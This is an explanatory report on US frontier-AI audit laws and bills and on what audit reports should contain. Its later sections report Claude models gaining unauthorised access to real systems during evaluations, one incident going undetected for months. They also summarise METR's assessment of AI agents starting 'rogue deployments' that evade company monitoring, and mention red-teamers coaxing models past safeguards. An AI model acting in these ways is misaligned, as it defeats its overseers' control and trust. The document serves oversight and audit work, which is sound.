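# What an Independent Audit Report on a Frontier AI Developer Should Contain

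## What is a frontier AI audit, and who must have one?

In a frontier AI audit, an independent auditor examines how a company that builds the most capable AI models manages the risk that those models will cause a catastrophe. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with a stated standard and signs a report of the result. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first US statute requiring such audits, and members of Congress have introduced a bill that would go further. The Illinois requirement does not take effect until 2028, so as of December 2026 no American law obliges any company to have such an audit.

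### The developer and its framework

American lawmakers call these companies frontier developers and identify them by computing power. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Anyone who trains such a model, or begins to, is a frontier developer. Computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, but a company can estimate it before training starts, which it can't do for the model's abilities.

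SB 315 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring tools, copyright and privacy all fall outside the definition, so an auditor under this law could issue a clean report on a company with serious problems in all three areas.

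A safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", is a company's own written account of how it finds and reduces catastrophic risks. SB 315 lists ten topics that a framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the review before a model goes to customers or into extensive internal use, and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The company decides what to promise on each topic. According to the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California has required frameworks from large developers since 1 January 2026, and New York's law takes effect a year later. Both dates are well before anyone has to audit the frameworks.

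*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the California approach as a bargain: because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, they design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. An audit is one way to do the checking. Under this approach, the company itself writes much of the text that an auditor checks it against.

### How an audit differs from a test, a red team and a system card

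People use the word "audit" loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as "closely related paradigms", which is reasonable for a survey of policy proposals. But someone who has to rely on an audit report needs a stricter definition.

In the strict sense, an auditor collects evidence about a company's conduct, measures that conduct against criteria, and reaches a conclusion that a named person signs. The criteria can be a statute, the company's own framework or some outside norm, and the auditor has no stake in the result. SB 315 includes all of these elements. Its criteria are the requirements in section 10. The auditor gets access to the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Neither the auditor nor the company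 may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the lead auditor signs the conclusion.

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might set a model 100 hacking tasks and report that it completed 62. This result describes the model, not the company's conduct. An auditor could use it as evidence when checking whether the company ran the test before release, as it had promised in its framework. If the framework sets the danger threshold at 50 tasks, the auditor could also check what the company did about the result.

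In a red-team exercise, testers attack a system to make it fail, for instance by coaxing a model past its safeguards until it gives instructions for a weapon. One successful attack proves that the safeguards have a flaw. A week of failed attacks is weaker evidence that they work, since the next attacker may be cleverer or more patient. The testers learn how well the safeguards resist attack, but little about whether the company maintains them or who would be told if they failed.

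A system card is the developer's own publication about a model, usually released alongside it, that describes the tests and safeguards. Under SB 315 it can also serve as the transparency report that the law requires with each new model, in which a large developer must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card may therefore include substantial outside work, but it is still the company's account of itself, and an auditor treats it as a set of claims to check.

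Latham & Watkins makes a similar distinction between the Illinois audit and the outside testing that companies already describe in their frameworks. California and New York law both require a large developer to explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The firm calls this a "self-described policy commitment", and a developer could meet the requirement without ever having an audit.

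The Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise than a purely internal review. In Illinois, however, the developer still picks and pays the auditor, so conflicts of interest may remain. The same explainer includes a warning that it remains "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. An auditor faces the same problem whenever test results are part of the evidence.

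AI audits are usually compared to financial audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, likens AI auditors to the big accounting firms, which stake their reputations on their clients' books, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after signing off on Enron's. The comparison works well for the auditor's independence and signature, but less well for the audit criteria. Accountants check a company's books against detailed rules that apply to every other company too, whereas the Coalition says the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2023.

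### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether the company did what a law or its own framework requires. Suppose a framework requires a biological-weapons test before every release. The auditor compares the year's release dates with the dates on the test reports and finds that one model went to customers on 3 March, but its test report is dated 20 March. This is a deviation even if the test was excellent and the model was harmless.

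An adequacy assessor judges whether the framework and practices, if followed exactly, are good enough to keep the risk acceptable. Suppose every test report at the same company predates the release, but the test is a multiple-choice quiz on microbiology. A compliance auditor would have nothing to report, but an adequacy assessor would report that a model could do badly on the quiz and still be able to talk a novice through laboratory work.

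SB 315 provides for compliance audits only, though the criteria are broader than the company's framework. Section 10 requires a large developer to publish a framework on the ten topics and comply with it, publish transparency reports, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit covers all of these duties. Latham & Watkins and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) both describe the audit as covering the Act's requirements, but the statutory wording is narrower and refers to "the requirements of this Section". The duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours is in section 15, and the whistleblower protections are in section 20. An auditor who followed the text would therefore check incident handling only against whatever the company's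 framework promises about it.

A weakness of compliance audits is that a company can pass more easily by promising less. The list of topics in section 10 offers some protection, because a framework that omitted model-weight security would breach the statute, though one that covered it in two vague sentences might not.

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would assign compliance audits and adequacy assessments to different people. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit. As the bill is worded, the auditor would check the company against whatever framework it had published, which is a weaker standard than the Illinois one. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The very largest developers would also need an adequacy assessment from an independent verification organization (IVO), a body federally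 licensed for the purpose. The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards are sufficient for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The term "IVO" does not have a stable meaning yet. The Transparency Coalition uses it for any outside body that verifies whether a developer complies with the law. In the FRONTIER Act, it means a licensed body that judges adequacy.

### Who must have an audit as of December 2026

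| Measure | Kind | Who it covers | What it involves | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Developers of a model above 10²⁶ operations, with over $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year | Annual compliance audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if later |
| California SB 813 | Law | No developer has to take part | Voluntary scheme for assessments by IVOs | 1 January 2027 |
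| California AB 1405 | Law | AI auditors | State registry; ban on unregistered auditors | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | No developer or auditor | Study of how to license IVOs | Licensing bill possible in early 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill | Above 10²⁶ operations, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Annual compliance audit | One year after enactment, or 90 days after first qualifying if later |
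| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill | Above 10²⁶ operations, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | The compliance audit, plus an IVO's adequacy assessment with reports at least every six months | For the assessment: one year after the first licence for an IVO able to take on the work, or 90 days after first qualifying if later |
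| White House accord | Pledge | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic | Hiring an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |

Only the first row is a legal duty to have an audit. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed that law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, Levi and colleagues report. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must "annually retain" an auditor and publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public reports could appear some way into 2028 or later. A company that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

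California considered requiring audits in its frontier AI law, but the enacted version leaves them out. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out amendments to the bill that became the law in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They included annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Latham & Watkins list an audit as "not required" in California and in New York.

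California did adopt two measures on 9 September 2026, both about who may audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the framework will include requirements for the expertise, methods and independence of IVOs, and working groups to identify safety standards. AB 1405 places stricter rules on auditors. The Transparency Coalition says it creates a registry and bans any unregistered person or company from offering or conducting an AI audit. Developers in California may still go without an audit, but an auditor that a San Francisco company hires to meet Illinois requirements may well need to register in California first.

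In HB 797, Virginia legislators directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation. If they act on the recommendations in 2027, Virginia would have licensed auditors, but no one would be required to hire them unless the new bill adds that duty.

The FRONTIER Act would reach further than any of these, but it is still a bill. As of September, LegiScan's page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only its introduction in the House and its referral to two committees, both on 23 July 2026. No committee appears to have voted on it since. The bill has sponsors from both parties. CBS News's *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September that OpenAI supports parts of it, and that this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party review.

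The federal bill's thresholds would cover a somewhat different set of companies from the Illinois ones. A start-up that had spent $1.5 billion on developing a frontier model over three years and earned $60 million would be far below the Illinois revenue line, but it would be a large developer under the federal bill. A conglomerate with enormous revenues that had trained a single frontier model and spent $400 million on AI in all would be above the Illinois revenue line, but it would not be a large developer under the federal bill. The federal penalties would also differ from those in Illinois, at up to $1 million per violation, with each day that a violation continued counting as a new one.

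Passage could also eliminate the only audit requirement that exists. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the state laws the preemption clause is meant to override. If Congress passed the present text before 2028, the Illinois requirement might disappear before anyone had carried out an audit under it. SB 315 itself also lets the state's emergency management agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute, provided that it requires independent audits at least as strict. Those audits would have to cover incident reporting, which the state's own audit does not.

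The White House pledge has the nearest date in the table. The accord was launched on 29 September, when the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December officials met the six signatories and agreed on dates. The companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of that month, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance with the accord by the same day. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work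 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

The wording doesn't specify what these auditors will do. "Monitor model safety" includes no criteria and doesn't mention a report or a signature. A company could keep the promise by hiring a firm for a full compliance audit or by paying a testing contractor to run evaluations.

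## What must the audit report contain?

The White House accord lets the companies and their auditors decide what, if anything, the auditors will put in writing. Illinois's SB 315, now Public Act 104-0538, lists seven items that every audit report must include. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a separate list for each of the two reports it would create, one from the compliance auditor and one from the IVO.

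*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fourth list of what a report should contain, this one from outside government. Its 48 authors include people at METR and Apollo Research, which already assess AI models from outside the companies.

All four lists are minimums, so an auditor may add to them.

| Item | Illinois SB 315, section 10(d)(2) | FRONTIER Act compliance audit, section 4(c)(2) | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment, section 5(f)(2) | Brundage and colleagues, section 5.8 |
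|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | No | No | Yes | Yes, with exclusions and the reasons for them |
| Time period | No | No | Yes | No |
| Materials | Nature of the information reviewed | Nature of the information reviewed | Yes | Detailed documentation, where possible |
| Methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the reasoning for each conclusion |
| Limitations | No | No | Yes | Where appropriate |
| Level of assurance | No | No | No | Yes |
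| Main conclusion | Whether the developer substantially complied with section 10 | Whether it substantially complied with its own framework | Whether its framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation are adequate | Overall conclusions and any reservations |
| Problems | Material deviations, with explanation and rationale | Material deviations, with explanation and rationale | Any failure, deficiency or material weakness | Issues that need remedying |
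| Internal controls | Detailed assessment | Detailed assessment | No, but covers governance policies and practices | No |
| Recommendations | How to improve compliance | How to improve compliance | Corrective actions needed for acceptable risk mitigation | How to remedy the issues |
| Audit personnel | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conflicts of interest | Procedures, and any conflicts of personnel | Procedures, and any conflicts of personnel | Certificate that there are none | No, but recommends disclosure elsewhere |
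| Signature | Lead auditor certifies the results | Lead auditor certifies the results | Lead partner certifies four matters | No, but favours signatures elsewhere |
| Anything else | No | No | Whatever federal rules add | No |

The two compliance lists are nearly identical, except that the federal one refers to the developer's framework where the Illinois one refers to "the requirements of this Section". The federal bill also corrects an unclear reference in SB 315, which requires the auditor to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for such implementation" although nothing earlier in the list mentions implementation. In the federal bill, the phrase clearly refers to implementing the framework.

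### The verdict on compliance

The main item in a compliance report is a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied". Under this standard, an auditor can pass a company that was a day late with one publication, but neither text specifies how much more leniency is allowed. Neither text requires a plain yes or no, so one auditor could give a short formal opinion while another could describe a year of conduct over several pages and leave the reader to decide. Comparing two developers will be difficult unless their auditors settle on a common form.

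If there were material deviations, the auditor must describe them and give an explanation and a rationale. For the model that went to customers 17 days before the date on its biological-weapons test report, the description consists of the two dates. The explanation might be that an outside laboratory returned its results late. The rationale is why the company went ahead anyway, perhaps because managers saw the model as a minor update of one they had already tested. The rationale is probably the most useful part for a reader, since forgetting a test is a different problem from deciding to skip it. But an auditor could arguably satisfy the requirement by copying the company's own account.

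The recommendations in a compliance report are meant only to help the company improve its policies and processes "for ensuring compliance". An auditor who thought the biological-weapons test was worthless would have no obvious place to write that. That criticism would belong in the IVO's report, which must include any corrective actions necessary to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The Illinois and federal compliance reports would differ most in what counts as a deviation. Suppose a company never sends the government its regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, and its framework doesn't mention the summaries. An Illinois auditor could report this as a material deviation from section 10. The federal bill includes a similar duty to send summaries to the Under Secretary of Commerce, but the federal compliance auditor would have no deviation to report, because the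 duty isn't in the framework. A misleading transparency report could go unreported by the federal auditor for the same reason. Breaking a promise made in the framework is a deviation under both texts.

### Internal controls and material weaknesses

The FRONTIER Act puts "internal controls" and "material weakness" in different reports, although in financial auditing a material weakness is a failing in internal controls. The compliance auditor must assess internal controls in detail, but reports problems as material deviations. The IVO must report any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" in achieving acceptable risk mitigation, but the list of what it must report doesn't include internal controls. SB 315 includes internal controls but not material weakness.

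The two approaches differ in substance as well as vocabulary. Imagine that a developer's framework requires two people to approve any access to model weights, and the logs show that one engineer approved his own requests for four months. The compliance auditor would describe this in the assessment of internal controls, and probably also report it as a material deviation. The IVO would start from the risk, asking how likely a theft was in those four months and what other defences were in place. If those defences were strong, the IVO might call the lapse only a deficiency.

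The internal-controls item names one control in particular, the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible. An organisation chart can easily prove designation, but empowerment is harder to prove because the auditor has to find out whether the executive in charge of safety could delay a release that the rest of the company wanted. This check comes closer than anything else in the compliance lists to testing whether the safety system can change what the company does.

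A very large developer would get both federal reports, and neither auditor would have to consider the other's report. The IVO could read the compliance report, since the bill gives it access to the records it reasonably needs. After each assessment, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings, including the IVO's "determination" of whether the developer conformed to its framework. But nothing in the IVO's list requires it to make that determination. The Under Secretary could add that requirement by rule. Otherwise, the developer might have to summarise a finding that the IVO never made.

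An IVO would have a strong incentive to report problems, because the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrective actions, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not carry them out. The compliance auditor needs no federal licence and faces no equivalent threat. However, an IVO worried about its licence might report so many minor deficiencies that the serious ones became hard to find.

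### What the compliance lists leave out

Some of the missing items are ones a reader would want to know first. Of the four lists, only the IVO's includes the time period covered. An Illinois report dated November 2028 could cover the previous twelve months or only the last two, and the Illinois list doesn't require the auditor to say which. SB 315 does require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which may fill the gap in practice.

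The IVO must also describe any limitation that kept it from assessing the framework thoroughly, and a separate provision on access requires it to report any material limit on scope, access or information. The compliance lists don't require auditors to report limitations, although both texts allow the developer to restrict note-taking and copying and to make auditors work on its premises. A careful auditor would explain under "methodology" how much these restrictions hindered the audit, but if a compliance report mentions no limitations, a reader can't conclude that there were none.

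Only Brundage and colleagues want the report to state its level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the conclusion deserves given the auditor's access and testing. Under the compliance lists, an auditor who spent a week reading documents and one who spent four months interviewing staff and rerunning tests could give the same verdict in the same words. A reader could work out the difference from the methodology, but only if it was detailed and the developer hadn't redacted it.

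They also want the auditor to give reasons for each conclusion and document the evidence separately, where that is possible without compromising the audit. Another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should then be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions, except where the first auditor used its own techniques. SB 315 requires much less, so an Illinois auditor could list 40 interviews and 300 documents without showing how any of them supported the verdict.

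Brundage and colleagues propose letting the company correct factual errors and respond to draft conclusions. Its objections would go into the final record where appropriate, so that readers could see how the auditor dealt with them. This would help readers tell whose rationale a compliance report gives, since the company's account and the auditor's would be separate.

Their report would also cover theft of user data, ordinary malfunctions and social harms such as addiction to AI, whereas the Illinois and federal audits centre on catastrophic risk. In one of their sample conclusions, the auditor agrees with the company that its models currently pose a low risk. A compliance auditor in Illinois does not have to reach such a conclusion.

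### California's list

California requires no frontier audits, but it lists what certain AI audit reports must contain. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must report the audit's scope and objectives, its results and the documentation behind them. The auditor must also report whether the company followed its internal safety standards and, where appropriate, how to fix each deficiency. A signed and dated statement must confirm that the audit met the statute's requirements. Like the compliance lists, this list omits the time period.

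The enacted text of California AB 1405 covers limitations more exactly than the federal bill does. The auditor must identify anything within the scope that went unassessed, along with any material gaps in evidence, information, systems or access. An auditor who planned to review security at three data centres but got into only two would have to report that the third went unassessed. Legislators added this requirement late. The March 2026 version in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) lacked it, but prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The enacted text does not include that prohibition.

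Licensed accountants may use their own report format and still satisfy the statute, as long as they cover the required subject matter and follow their profession's standards. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company. The auditor does not have to give it to anyone else, and no one has to publish it.

It isn't clear whether the California list will apply to frontier audits. The ban on unregistered auditors begins on 1 January 2029 and covers audits of controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law". An Illinois auditor would examine many of the controls that a developer needs under California's framework law, so a single report might have to satisfy both lists. But AB 1405 does not affect audits under another statute that becomes operative before its own "effective dates", and the Illinois requirement starts a year before the ban, so Illinois audits may fall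 outside it. Until this is settled, it is safest for an Illinois auditor working in California to include the limitations.

SB 813, the law that sets up California's voluntary IVO scheme, does not list what an audit report must contain. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires each IVO to report to the state every year about itself, summarising its standards and methods and describing any changes to its application or to the governance and funding that bear on its independence. An earlier version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the state develop standards for how auditors assess AI systems, but legislators dropped this before the bill passed.

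### Names and conflicts of interest

The remaining items are about the auditor rather than the developer. Both compliance lists require the names of the personnel involved in the audit. SB 315 requires an audit firm to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, but those experts may not have worked on the audit in question. The names let a reader check the team's expertise, and a list of accountants with no machine-learning researchers would be a warning sign. A reader could also find out whether any of them had worked for the developer the year before.

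The list doesn't have to include roles, qualifications or hours, so an eminent researcher who attended one meeting could appear alongside the person who led the testing, with nothing to distinguish them. The names should normally be public, because personal privacy is not among the stated grounds for redacting a compliance report.

An IVO's report doesn't have to list personnel. The Under Secretary would have details of the IVO's proposed staff and subcontractors from its licence application, but the public might see only the lead partner's name. An IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment if the subcontractor meets the same rules on qualifications and conflicts, and the IVO remains responsible for the whole report. But a reader might never learn that a different firm had done, for example, the biological-weapons testing.

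The compliance auditor must describe how it manages conflicts of interest and disclose any that its personnel have. This disclosure covers individuals, whereas the ban on financial interests between the audit firm and the developer may not. If the auditor disclosed that one of its security testers owned $400,000 of the developer's shares, a reader would want to know how much of the report depended on that tester. That may be hard to work out from a list of names without roles.

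Disclosures like this may be common. Brundage and colleagues point out that many frontier AI experts hold equity in the companies, and that former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. Excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. As a compromise, they recommend that lead auditors have no direct equity in the company and disclose indirect interests, such as a fund that holds its shares. Everyone else on the audit should disclose any equity they hold. A recent employee could still work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task.

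The report may omit the most important conflict of interest, the auditor's financial dependence on the developer. Even though the fee can't depend on the result, an auditor may suspect that next year's contract does. According to Brundage and colleagues, the usual warning sign in other fields is a client that provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. They suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. The Illinois disclosure covers conflicts "of any personnel involved in the audit", so an auditor could reasonably leave out how much of the firm's income came from the developer. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for AI evaluations, does require evaluators to disclose financial dependence.

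California prohibits certain conflicts of interest instead of requiring the report to disclose them. Under CalMatters' text of AB 1405, registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months. Individuals may not seek a job with the company while they are working on its audit. The March draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the enacted law doesn't, so an auditor could apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. Because the California report needn't include names or conflicts, its readers would have no way to check whether auditors followed these rules.

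### Signatures and certifications

In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign the report, "certifying the results of the audit". This ties the conclusion to a person, whose record readers can follow across years and clients. If a lead auditor had passed two developers that were later found to be ignoring their frameworks, readers would have reason to be careful with a third report signed by the same person. California's requirement is looser. "The AI auditor" must sign the statement, but the statute defines an AI auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, so a firm's signature may be enough. The March draft would have required each auditor to sign.

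There is little evidence that signatures improve audits. Brundage and colleagues write that requiring lead auditors to sign has improved results in financial auditing, but they cite only one study. The idea is plausible, since people tend to be more careful with work that carries their name. But financial auditors of US public companies also have detailed standards and an oversight board that inspects their work. An AI auditor's signature is backed by weaker standards and less oversight, and no one can measure its effect in frontier audits until there are signed reports to study.

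A firm could get around the conflict rules by appointing a lead auditor with no ties to the developer as a front, while a subcontractor with close ties did the real work. Brundage and colleagues see this as another reason to require a signature. A signature wouldn't stop the arrangement, but it may help by making the lead auditor take personal responsibility for the subcontractor's conclusions.

An IVO's lead partner would have to certify more than a compliance auditor does: that the report is accurate and omits no material information, that the IVO was qualified to do the work and has no conflicts of interest, and that the assessment complied with federal regulations.

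The certificate of accuracy is the most useful of these to a reader, because later events can prove it wrong. If an IVO knew that a model had failed a test and left this out of the report, the certificate was false when the partner signed it. The certificate also makes the limitations item more important, since an IVO that couldn't see something should say so before certifying that nothing material is missing. The public will find the certificate harder to use, because the partner certifies the full report while the public reads a redacted version, which may legally omit material information.

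The certificate of qualification is less useful to a reader. The report contains no list of personnel to compare it with, so the certificate adds little to the fact that the IVO has a licence. The certificate on conflicts depends on regulations that don't exist yet. If the regulations allowed small shareholdings, a partner could truthfully certify that the IVO had no conflicts even though several assessors owned shares. An Illinois auditor would probably have had to disclose those shares. The certificate of compliance with regulations concerns procedure, and an IVO can follow every rule and still misjudge a model. An outsider could check this certificate against the published rules where the report described the methods in enough detail.

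None of the four certifies that the developer's risk is acceptable. That judgement is in the body of the report, and the partner vouches for it only indirectly, by certifying that the report is accurate. The Illinois lead auditor signs for the results themselves, but those results concern compliance, not risk.

The penalties for a false certificate would be limited. An IVO that knowingly made a material misrepresentation or omission would violate the bill and could lose its licence, but the civil penalties in section 5 apply to developers, not to IVOs. A licensed IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its willful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. The injured person or the family would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and they would fail if the IVO had acted consistently with its duties under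 section 5 and the applicable federal rules.

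## How should the report state its scope, period and materials?

A lead auditor who signs a report vouches only for what the audit covered. If the auditor never looked at a particular model, subsidiary or month of logs, the report provides no evidence about it. Readers can allow for such gaps if they know about them, but the compliance lists let auditors omit most of the necessary details, so readers rely heavily on each auditor to describe the work carefully.

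### What the scope statement should identify

The scope statement should name the legal entities the auditor examined. A developer might train its models in one company, sell access to them through a second and run its data centres through a third. An auditor who examined only the second company might never see the servers that hold the models' weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, affiliates' revenue and spending count towards the size thresholds, but the audit duty falls on the developer.

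Models are harder to identify than companies. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer usually has many at once, including saved versions from different stages of training, research models, previews for business partners and versions adapted for particular customers. An auditor who looks only at the flagship product could correctly find it well controlled and still miss a riskier model, a mistake they call "portfolio blindness".

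The auditor should record a model's configuration as well as its exact name, because the name alone may not be enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so a test of Fable would reveal little about what Mythos will do for the people who can use it. Brundage and colleagues add that small changes to a model's filters, tools or standing instructions can alter the risk even when the model itself stays the same.

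The scope statement should also include models that the public can't use. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not intend to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model. An audit of only public products would have left out what was probably Anthropic's most capable model. The federal bill avoids this problem by requiring IVO assessments to cover catastrophic risks from internal use.

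Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a narrower rule. The company's risk reports need to cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports, either by automating research or through misalignment (acting on aims its developer did not intend). This keeps the reports shorter, but it lets the company decide what to leave out. An outside auditor could make that decision visible by also listing the excluded models.

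The phrase "catastrophic risk" is too vague to show which risks the auditor considered. Anthropic's policy uses it in its plain meaning, not in any statutory sense. The company's August 2026 risk report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that cyber risks are not among the core categories. The Illinois and federal definitions both include certain cyberattacks, so an auditor who borrowed the company's categories would leave those attacks out of a statutory audit. Readers can deal with an exclusion much more easily when it is explicit. Anthropic's February report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was limited to threats caused largely by the model's own actions and excluded those that depend on people's harmful intentions, so readers know not to look there for a conclusion about terrorists.

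The auditor should also state which parts and versions of the safety framework the audit tested. Anthropic's policy changed on 24 February, 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026, so an auditor covering the first half of the year would have needed five versions. The February version dropped the company's commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did, so a decision that deviated from the policy in January could have been permissible in March.

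The report should give a reason for each exclusion. Brundage and colleagues list lack of resources, inapplicability and denial of access as examples. If the auditor skipped nuclear risks because the budget ran out, someone else can do the work next year, but if the company refused to hand over the relevant test results, the reader also has reason to worry about the company.

### One date or a whole period

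An auditor can conclude that a safeguard was in place as of 30 June, or that it was in place from 1 January to 30 June. Reaching a conclusion about a single date takes less work, because the auditor only has to check whether the safeguard was in place that day. To cover the whole period, the auditor needs logs or samples from all six months.

An audit that covers only a single date can miss lapses that have ended. For example, if an engineer approved his own access to model weights for four months and the company fixed the problem in May, an auditor who checked the approval system on 30 June would find it working.

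A conclusion about a period can hide a recent change. Suppose an audit covers January to June, and the company switched off one of its monitors on 28 June. The monitor ran for 98 percent of the period, so the auditor might fairly conclude that the company had substantially complied. But someone deciding in July whether to rely on the model would care more about the last three days. The safest course is for the report to give a conclusion about the period and separately describe how things stood at the end of it.

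Anthropic's risk reports, which are self-assessments rather than audits, come close to this. Each has a coverage date, and the company's policy requires it to describe the models and safeguards as of that date and to discuss noteworthy departures, including temporary ones, from the practices in the previous report.

The August report described a serious lapse of this sort. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the filters on contractors' chats had been off for eleven months. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively worsened its previous rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. An auditor who checked the filters on a single day after Anthropic restored them would have found nothing wrong. Even an audit of the whole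 period might have missed the lapse if its scope included customers' conversations but not contractors'.

The report came out on 14 August, 30 days after its coverage date of 15 July, which is the longest gap the policy allows. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that during this gap, on 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident from its own testing.

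The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April, well before the coverage date. Members of Congress (2026) noted in a letter to the company that, by Anthropic's own account, the incident went undetected for roughly three months, and that Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July. So on 15 July, Anthropic could have written in good faith that it knew of no such incident.

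Anthropic did take some later events into account. Axios reported that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. But Anthropic's policy makes including such information optional, and the company does not guarantee that its coverage of anything after the coverage date is complete. A reader therefore can't assume that an unmentioned event from early August didn't matter.

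An auditor could avoid this ambiguity by stating when they stopped considering new information about the period, as well as the period's first and last days. Financial auditors do something similar when they look for important events between the end of the period and the date of their report.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published by the nonprofit METR in May 2026, is the fullest published example of an outside assessment stating its scope, period and materials. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

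METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment could withstand the companies' security and monitoring. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

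METR designed the assessment to cover companies rather than individual models, and to be repeated periodically rather than tied to product launches. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that this is a much more promising way to assess misalignment than examining one model when it is released publicly. That seems right for a risk that arises inside the company, where employees may use a model for months before its release, or use one that is never released.

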